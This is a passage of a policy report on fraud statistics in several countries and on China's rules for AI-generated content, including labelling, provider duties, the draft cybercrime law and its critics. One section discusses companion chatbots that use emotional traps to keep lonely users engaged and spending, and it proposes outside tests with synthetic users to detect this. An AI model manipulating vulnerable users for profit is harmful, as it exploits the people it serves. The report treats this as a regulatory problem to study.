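| Singapore | Scam and cybercrime cases, 2025 | Down 24.8% |
| Hong Kong | All deception cases, 2025 | Down 2.9% |
| Australia | Reported scam losses, 2024 | Down about 26% |
| UK | Losses to authorised payment fraud, 2025 | Up 19% |
| US | Losses from internet crime reported to the FBI, 2025 | Up 26% |
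| Japan | Losses to phone and social media fraud, first half of 2025 | 2.6 times the year before |

Singapore's decline in fraud is the strongest evidence that a country can reduce fraud without China's law, its police app or its five-year restrictions on people who lend out accounts. Cases in Singapore fell by nearly 14,000 in 2025, to 41,974, and losses fell by about 18%, to S$913.1 million ($700 million). China's unbroken run of falling cases began only in October of that year. According to Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre, losses there fell in 2024, before the country's new duties on companies existed.

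China's measures may still help. Singapore uses several of them, including police alerts to victims, fast tracing of payments and visits to people in danger, so the fall in its losses is evidence for those tools in particular. Rising losses in Japan, the UK and the US also count against the idea that fraud fell everywhere in 2025 and governments merely took the credit.

Hong Kong is the closest comparison with the mainland, because most people there and in neighbouring Guangdong can speak Cantonese. Guangdong's police reported a 17.4% fall in fraud in 2025. The Hong Kong Police Force's *Law and order situation in Hong Kong in 2025* (2026) gives a fall of only 2.9%, to 43,212 cases, while losses fell by 11.3% to HK$8.1 billion ($1 billion). Other crime fell faster, so deception's share of all recorded crime rose from about 47% to 48.5%. Online investment fraud rose by 30.7%, and losses from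 it by 58.4%.

This is some evidence that mainland measures work, since gangs could presumably call either side of the border. But nearly 29% of Hong Kong's deception cases were online shopping frauds, and police there linked part of the increase to concerts at a new stadium. Phone deception, counted separately, fell by 6.3%. Guangdong's figure may also cover different offences.

Definitions distort comparisons between countries even more. Reported losses per person are about $140 in Hong Kong, $115 in Singapore, $60 in the US and $11 in the UK, but these figures count different things, so they don't show how easily people in each country are fooled. The British figure covers only authorised payments that banks recorded. The American one includes many kinds of internet crime against businesses, and the Hong Kong one covers every kind of deception. Some figures are also given for the wrong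 year. Altwlkany and colleagues give Australian losses of A$3.1 billion for 2023, which appears to be the 2022 total that the consumer regulator published the following year. China does not publish total losses, so it cannot be included in this comparison.

The way a country treats victims also affects how many it counts. A British victim who reports a fraud usually gets reimbursed, while a Chinese victim may get only a police interview and perhaps the hope of recovering some money later. Britain should therefore record a larger share of its fraud than China does, which will make its figures look worse even if fraud is equally common in both countries.

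Scam compounds also make national results hard to compare, because they target victims in many countries at once. When police in Myanmar or Cambodia clear a compound that targeted Chinese speakers, cases may fall in Singapore and Hong Kong as well as on the mainland, so China's campaign abroad might explain some of Singapore's improvement. Ranking countries by how much their cases fell would also make China look more successful if gangs switched from Chinese victims to Japanese or American ones.

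Judging by which types of scam rose and fell, raids on the compounds probably explain some of Singapore's fall but not all of it. Investment fraud is a speciality of the compounds, so raids should have reduced it, but it grew sharply in Hong Kong and the UK in 2025. Singapore reports significant falls in job scams and calls from fake friends, which may well come from compounds, but also in online shopping scams, which do not need a compound.

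In Singapore, scams moved between platforms on a smaller scale. After the police required designated services to disrupt criminal activity, the number of scams fell significantly on Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Telegram and the online marketplace Carousell, but rose by 37.8% on TikTok.

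## Using the same method against other AI deception

The Anti-Fraud Law makes companies check who their customers are, watch for misuse of their services and help police trace a deception to its source. Chinese regulators began applying the same method to AI-generated content in January 2023, six weeks after the law took effect. Their rules now extend well beyond fraud, to subjects such as rumours, faked celebrity advertisements and companion chatbots.

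### Identity checks, provider duties and labels

The regulators started with deep synthesis, their term for using AI to generate or alter text, sound, images or video. Provisions in force since 10 January 2023 require companies that offer such tools to verify users' identities before letting them publish. A phone number is enough, because real-name registration already ties it to a person. Companies whose tools edit faces or voices must also prompt users to get the consent of the person they are imitating. According to the legal publisher Conventus Law, Article 16 requires companies to mark what their tools produce and to keep logs.

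The Interim Measures for generative AI followed in August 2023. They make a provider responsible for what its service generates. If the provider finds someone using the service for something illegal, it must warn, restrict or cut off the user, keep the records and report the case. Article 26 of the Anti-Fraud Law requires something similar of internet companies. The measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China.

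Both sets of rules called for labels but left the details open. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes the labelling measures of 2025 as the response. They took effect on 1 September 2025 together with a mandatory national standard, and they require two kinds of label:

- A visible label tells the reader, viewer or listener that AI made the content. In a text it must combine "AI" or "artificial intelligence" with a word such as "generated" or "synthetic".
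- An embedded label is in the file's metadata, the information stored alongside the picture or sound. It records that the content is synthetic and which company's service produced it.

The measures, reproduced in English in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, require platforms to read the embedded label in uploaded files. If the metadata identifies the content as AI-generated, the platform tells viewers that it is. If only the uploader declares it, the platform describes the content as possibly AI-generated. If neither does but the platform notices traces of AI, it describes the content as suspected of being AI-generated.

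Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* describes the idea behind the rule as a shift from reviewing content after publication to controlling risk when a tool generates the content. The Anti-Fraud Law made a similar shift, from punishing fraudsters to preventing fraud.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, includes a new Article 20 that gives regulators a basis for later rules but does not specify what an AI company must do about a customer who deceives people. The article commits the state to supporting AI research, data and computing infrastructure while improving ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision, according to Jin's *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行* (2026). *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also identifies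 state support for AI as the most notable change.

### Compliance and label removal

Yu, who heads the internet regulator's technology bureau, said that the big platforms had complied quickly, labelling had spread fast and there was noticeably less room for disinformation, according to Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*. Yu's bureau helps to run the labelling system, and nobody seems to have published an independent count of how much AI content carries a label. An outside group could check fairly cheaply by uploading a few thousand AI videos, some without metadata, and counting how many the platforms label.

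Many services were breaking some rule, according to enforcement figures. In the first stage of a campaign against the misuse of AI, the regulator dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million items, according to the July 2026 issue of *人工智能月刊*, a bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. The bulletin's summary does not separate missing labels from other violations. Police carried out more than 600 inspections of AI services in the first half of 2026 and took action in over 30 cases, with penalties from warnings to closure (何). That is about one action for every 20 inspections. If police chose services they already suspected, the rate among all services would be lower.

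Some of the clearest penalties did not depend on labels, because the market regulator could act on advertisements that were false or unapproved. In October 2025 it publicised a fine of 1.2 million yuan ($170,000) for a company whose advertisements showed an AI-generated "inheritor" of a thousand-year-old ointment recipe. Another company had to pay 200,000 yuan for using AI to imitate a famous presenter and claiming that ordinary food had healing effects. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025) lists both among cases of illegal advertising.

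Labels are also easy to lose. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China further regulates AI-generated content* explains that the measures ban anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding them, and from supplying tools for doing so. But a user can crop out a visible mark, and a screen recording produces a new file without the original metadata. Providers may also legally supply content without a visible label if a user requests it and accepts responsibility for labelling it. They must keep a log of who received it for at least six months.

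That log could help police trace a fraudster who used a registered service. The embedded label is less useful because it identifies only the most recent platform to distribute the file. Yu attributed this limit to cost. The rules also do not require platforms to detect AI content, so a file without metadata may pass without a warning if its uploader is dishonest.

Li Zonghui, a legal scholar in Nanjing, says in Global Times' *China releases notice requiring AI-generated content be properly labelled* that labels can effectively prevent deepfakes and deter deliberate AI fraud. This is plausible for people who unknowingly pass on a fake and for students tempted to cheat, but much less so for a gang, which already risks prison and has little reason to fear a labelling fine. Viewers may also start to treat unlabelled content as genuine, which would help anyone who removes a label.

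### The draft cybercrime law

Jiang Guoli, the police official who described the three forms of AI crime in July 2026, also listed the ministry's responses. The ministry's risk models turn suspicious call patterns into warnings for local forces. It was also studying a security review for AI services and drafting safety standards for AI-written code and synthetic images. Police had punished more than 190 people over the AI-generated rumours.

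Jiang said the ministry was also pushing for the Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law, which it had published as a draft in January. Its explanatory note argues that punishing individual cases afterwards cannot contain the trade that supplies criminals. The draft would add these duties for AI:

| Who | Duty | Article |
|---|---|---|
| AI generation services | Detect and block users who make or spread rumours, insults or defamation | 40 |
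| Platforms and phone makers | Find AI content without a label, then label or remove it | 41 |
| Network operators | Assess the risk of crime before launching new technology | 42 |
| AI providers | Detect and stop users' illegal activity, keep records and report it to the police | 42 |
| Network operators | Give police and state security technical access and help with decryption | 51 |

The Anti-Fraud Law leaves open whether a chatbot's provider must watch for customers who use it to defraud people. Article 42 would clearly require this. Its fines are the same as the Anti-Fraud Law's fines for companies, up to 5 million yuan.

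Some of the draft's safeguards are weaker than those in the Anti-Fraud Law. Article 16 would require a company to check objections promptly but, unlike the Anti-Fraud Law, would not require it to give reasons. The draft also has no purpose limitation like the two in the Anti-Fraud Law, although it covers many more kinds of data. Article 5 is a stronger safeguard, because it ties a company's duties to its size, its capabilities and the service it offers.

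The draft is not law. NPC Observer's *Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law of the People’s Republic of China* shows that the legislature listed it as a backup project every year from 2021 to 2025. People's Daily's *全国人大常委会法工委通报拟审议的法律草案情况* (2026) does not include it among the bills for the August 2026 session.

### Services a deceiver cannot avoid

The argument for using the method more widely depends on the assumptions that deceivers have to go through a few identifiable services, that those services can detect the deception, that their false alarms are tolerable, and that whoever decides what is deceptive can be trusted. If any of these assumptions is false for some kind of deception, success against fraud is a poor reason to expect success there.

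Telecom fraudsters usually depend on intermediaries to reach victims and collect money. AI seemed to add another point of control, because a fraudster who needs a chatbot or voice cloner also needs a company that runs one.

Open models remove that point. The developer of an open model publishes its files, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computer. Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek publish such models. A gang that runs one privately offers no service to the public, so the generative AI measures do not apply to it. The model's output also carries no label unless the software adds one and the gang leaves it there.

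A company may know very little about how people use its AI service, even if the service is registered. In July 2026 the internet regulator announced that seven generative AI services that run on the phone itself had completed registration, according to the Merits & Tree bulletin. The regulator knows which companies supply them, but if the phone does all the processing, the company may never receive the conversation in which a user asks for help with a scam.

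The draft cybercrime law would close part of this gap. Article 19 bans anyone from renting out computing power to customers they know will use it for crime, which could affect gangs that run open models on rented servers. The authorities would have to show that the server company knew, and a gang with its own machines would not be covered. Article 41 would make phone makers look for unlabelled AI content, but it does not specify whether the checking must stay on the phone. Because deceivers can avoid regulated AI tools, the draft would increase monitoring of everybody who receives messages.

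Payment is harder for scammers to avoid, because the money has to reach somebody whichever AI model wrote the messages, and the recipient's bank can hold it. Political deception succeeds when people believe it, so there is no payment to stop. After the first account posts a fake, honest people can spread it, and checking their identities reveals nothing about who made it.

### What those services can detect

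A label shows whether AI made something, not whether it deceives people. For example, a film dubbed by AI deceives nobody, but a real video of a riot can deceive people if it is given the wrong date.

Fraud controls mostly don't require anyone to decide whether a story is true, because banks and carriers can check accounts and the origin of calls instead.

The nearest equivalent for speech is a network of fake accounts. Article 28 of the draft would ban people from publishing through large numbers of accounts they did not register, and from selling fake comments, shares and likes. A platform could find many of these accounts from shared devices or identical posting times, whatever opinions they express. But the article would also ban "publishing false information", and a platform cannot tell from login patterns whether a post is false.

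### The price of a false alarm

Whether a false alarm is tolerable depends on what it costs and what a correct alarm saves. Suppose a bank delays a payment for a day. Let p be the chance that the payment is fraudulent, L the money a correct delay saves, and C what a day's wait costs an honest customer. The delay is worthwhile when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C.

Victims of Yu's gold-trading gang lost an average of 157,000 yuan. If an honest customer would accept 100 yuan for the wait, delaying a payment of that size makes sense even if only one flagged payment in 1,570 is fraudulent. For a payment of 10,000 yuan, about one in 100 would have to be fraudulent. About one in 400 of Alipay's usual warnings was followed by fraud, so with that accuracy a day's delay would be reasonable for the large payment and excessive for the small one. The 100 yuan is an assumption, and a buyer who could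 lose a house because of the delay would want much more.

This calculation works because money mostly keeps its value during a one-day hold and the bank can release it. A post about tomorrow's protest or vote may be useless by the time a platform restores it. Removing it also harms readers who never learn that it existed and so cannot complain. There is no common unit for comparing that loss with the harm a fake would have done, so whoever sets the threshold is making a political decision.

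### Who decides what is deceptive

In a fraud case, the victim can usually say whether they were tricked, and bank records show where the money went. Officials may still misuse the data, as they have misused other crime campaigns in Tibet, but they have little reason to lie about whether a pensioner lost 50,000 yuan.

They do have an interest in what counts as a rumour. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for making false statements after he warned colleagues about a SARS-like illness, which turned out to be COVID-19. The police withdrew the reprimand that March, after his death and an investigation by the central government. Although he misidentified the virus, he was right about the danger, and automatically blocking his message would have repeated the police's mistake more quickly.

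The amended Cybersecurity Law requires cybersecurity work to follow the leadership of the Communist Party, and Article 3 of the draft cybercrime law requires the same of cybercrime prevention. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan explains in *构建多方协同治理格局 合力共筑网络安全屏障* that this means keeping to the correct political direction, guidance of public opinion and values. An authority with that task cannot neutrally judge whether a video that embarrasses the Party is fake.

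### Four cases

These conditions produce different results for different kinds of AI deception.

| Case | Who could act | What they can check | Cost of a false alarm | Who could settle a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned-voice call demanding money | Banks and carriers | The receiving account and the origin of the call | A few hours' delay | The person whose voice it was |
| Fake job interview | Job sites, then lenders | Whether the employer exists and the recruiter works there | A late advertisement | The real employer |
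| AI companion that manipulates its user | The provider and app stores | Conversations, spending and hours of use | From a pop-up to a breach of privacy | A consumer regulator or court |
| Political deepfake | Platforms | Fake accounts and the file's origin | Lost public debate | No neutral official body in China |

The anti-fraud method fits cloned-voice calls best. China's content labels contribute almost nothing, because a phone call carries no file metadata and a gang will not add a spoken warning. A short payment hold helps because it gives a frightened parent time to phone the child whose voice was cloned, but it fails if the gang sends a courier for cash or gold.

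In a fake job interview, an AI-generated recruiter may ask for a "training deposit" or may only want the applicant's identity card and face video. A bank can stop the deposit but not the identity theft, because no money moves until somebody uses the applicant's face to take out a loan. The best point of control is therefore the job site, which could ask the named employer to confirm each recruiter before an advertisement appears. The site would not have to judge whether a face is real, and a small business delayed by mistake would lose a few days. The check would not protect applicants who find the job in a private chat group, so in those cases the lender would need something stronger than a face scan.

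With companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, the intermediary may itself be the deceiver. A bank gains nothing when its customer pays a fraudster, but a companion company earns more when a lonely user stays longer and buys extras. China's measures on such services took effect in July 2026. The internet regulator's draft, published in December 2025, barred providers from using emotional traps or misleading information to push users into unreasonable decisions, and required a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use.

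The measures target "emotional interaction", and a customer service bot with a warm manner is a borderline case. Jia and Long (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, noted that the draft would benefit from a clearer definition of the term and could, as worded, cover services provided from abroad.

A chatbot's provider can easily detect manipulation because it holds every message, but it has little reason to report itself. A regulator would need outside tests, and could create test users who express varying degrees of loneliness to measure whether the chatbot asks the loneliest ones for more money. With test accounts, officials would also not have to read real users' conversations. App store refunds or monthly limits can reduce users' financial losses, but payment controls do not affect a free chatbot that turns its user against a relative.

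The method fits political deepfakes worst. A mayor shown accepting a bribe in a fake recording can deny it, but a mayor who really took the bribe would deny it too, so a platform could hide a real recording or leave a fake one up. Courts offer a narrower remedy, in which the person imitated brings the complaint and has to show a violation of their own rights. Bird & Bird reports that the Beijing Internet Court published eight typical AI cases in the autumn of 2025, including disputes over synthetic voices and face swaps. Such a case takes too long to stop a fake on the eve of a vote, and it depends on judges who would also rule against the mayor if the recording were real.

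### The case Chinese officials make abroad

China promotes its work against fraud abroad mainly as police cooperation. On 10 September 2026, representatives of 46 founding and 34 observer countries met in Lianyungang, Jiangsu province, to establish the International Alliance Combating Telecom and Cyber Fraud. The founders include Vietnam, Laos, Kenya, Cambodia, Pakistan and Russia. Xinhua's *China-initiated international alliance to combat telecom, cyber fraud established* (2026) describes it as an intergovernmental organisation for cooperation between law enforcement agencies.

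That July, Jiang argued that such a body was needed because gangs work from remote areas abroad with a complete supply chain for software, recruiting victims and laundering money. Legal systems and enforcement standards differ, and police in different countries have trouble sharing information, making joint arrests and sending suspects home. The Hong Kong China News Agency's *國際打擊電信網絡詐騙聯盟在江蘇連雲港成立* (2026), which reports his remarks, also links the alliance to the Global Security Initiative, China's programme for reshaping international security cooperation.

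Some foreign officials went further and praised the Chinese approach itself. In *International anti-telecom fraud alliance launched in China*, Zhao (2026) reports that Ouch Channora of Cambodia's interior ministry said China's experience could provide useful lessons, pointing mainly to the two countries' joint police work. Supporters make a separate claim for the AI rules. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* describes the labelling standard as a more concrete "Chinese model" for governing AI worldwide.

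The number of members is good evidence that many governments want help with fraud gangs, but weak evidence that they want China's domestic system, because joining a police alliance does not commit a country to real-name registration, a police app or rules on rumours. Countries can work with China against fraud without having to adopt its internet law, as the United States and the United Arab Emirates did in a 2026 joint operation that led to 276 arrests.

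Whether the alliance will achieve much is also uncertain. When China presented the concept paper, the police ministry official Zhao Xin said that 20 countries were interested but declined to name them. Commsrisk, a website on risks in the telecoms industry, commented that writing a concept paper is much easier than getting countries to work together, but also that China had challenged governments that talk about cooperation and do little. The later growth to 46 founders reduces this doubt somewhat, but the alliance has published no results yet.

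The Chinese alliance also has a rival of sorts in the Global Partnership against Online Scams (2025). Thailand, Bangladesh, Nepal, Peru and the United Arab Emirates formed it in December 2025 at a conference that Thailand organised with the UN's drugs and crime office. TikTok joined as a member, while the Chinese alliance is for governments.

The alliance's mandate covers telecom fraud "and related crimes". Any agreement on sharing data or returning suspects needs to limit which crimes count as related. Otherwise, a government could describe a critic who raised money online as a fraud suspect and ask another member to hand over the person's records.

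### The critics' case

Human Rights Watch (2026) accepts that the draft cybercrime law addresses real crimes, including fraud and child abuse material. It objects that offences such as "disrupting online order" are vague enough to punish legitimate speech, and that the draft provides no meaningful oversight. Article 57, for example, would let officials blacklist people who break real-name rules and order companies to restrict their cards and accounts. It sets no end date and no procedure for getting off the list. The police ministry has already shown that it can write better rules, since its 2024 rules on fraud offenders include time limits and a written appeal.

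The draft would also apply to people outside China. If foreigners spread false information that harms China's interests, Article 55 would let officials freeze their property or bar them from the country. The legal technique that lets police seize a scam boss's assets could then be used against a foreign journalist or researcher.

Nie (2026), in *New PRC Cybercrime Law Heralds Digital Iron Curtain*, argues that the draft outlaws privacy tools because of what they can do, whatever the user intends. This is largely right about software that automatically switches between batches of internet addresses, which Article 14 bans outright, and about tools for reaching blocked foreign content, which Article 44 bans. Article 15 is milder on software that fakes a phone's location, whose makers would have to register with the police and record every buyer's identity. That would still remove the anonymity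 that many people would want from it.

Defenders can reply that China blocked foreign websites and punished online speech long before it had an anti-fraud law, so fraud control did not create the censorship. Human Rights Watch notes that many of the draft's restrictions already exist in other laws. Scrapping the draft, as the group recommends, would leave those restrictions in place and lose Article 42's useful duty to assess new technology for criminal risks.

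The history of the rules supports the critics on a different point, that fraud control can gradually lead to speech control in a country where the police ministry can draft the law that extends its own powers. The duties spread from phone cards in 2016 to telecom fraud in 2022, and the 2026 draft would extend them to nearly all online crime. In July 2026 the internet regulator published another draft, on online abuse, which includes identity checks and ways to trace AI content (CMS's *China releases draft law on anti-cyberviolence for public comment* (2026)). Each step had a reasonable aim, but each also made the next one easier because the companies had already built the systems for identifying and reporting people.

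### Borrowing single parts under court supervision

Other countries could copy individual measures. Payment holds, checks on where calls come from and bans on mass-calling equipment all rely on things a company can verify without reading messages. Several governments already use versions of these measures that allow appeals to an outside body. The labelling rules are also attracting interest. In July 2026 the legislator Michelle Tang asked the Hong Kong government whether it would draw on practice elsewhere to pass a law on AI labels.

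Courts could set the limits on measures that do involve private messages. A bank might hold a suspicious payment at once, but police would need a judge's approval within, say, three days to keep it frozen. An AI provider could cut off a customer who was running a scam, but police would need a warrant to read the customer's conversations. The law could require the authorities to use fraud data only against fraud and to delete it after a fixed period.

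Police could still freeze accounts immediately if a judge had to approve each freeze by a later deadline, which answers their strongest objection, that review would slow them down. The reviews would add work for the courts. If a country's police froze 100,000 accounts a year and a judge needed 15 minutes for each, the reviews would take 25,000 hours, or roughly 15 full-time judges, which a large country could afford.

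A harder objection is that the measures may work less well alone. A Chinese bank can act on a police alert partly because a carrier or platform has already linked a phone number to a verified person. A country without real-name phone cards would have less data and might catch fewer frauds. No controlled study shows how much each measure depends on the others.

Critics can also doubt that a borrowed measure will stay limited. Parliaments may widen a fraud law after a frightening deepfake, and judges often approve what police ask for. Court orders give no protection if judges never refuse them, so a government that borrows these measures should publish how many requests its courts reject and how many frozen accounts turn out to belong to innocent people.
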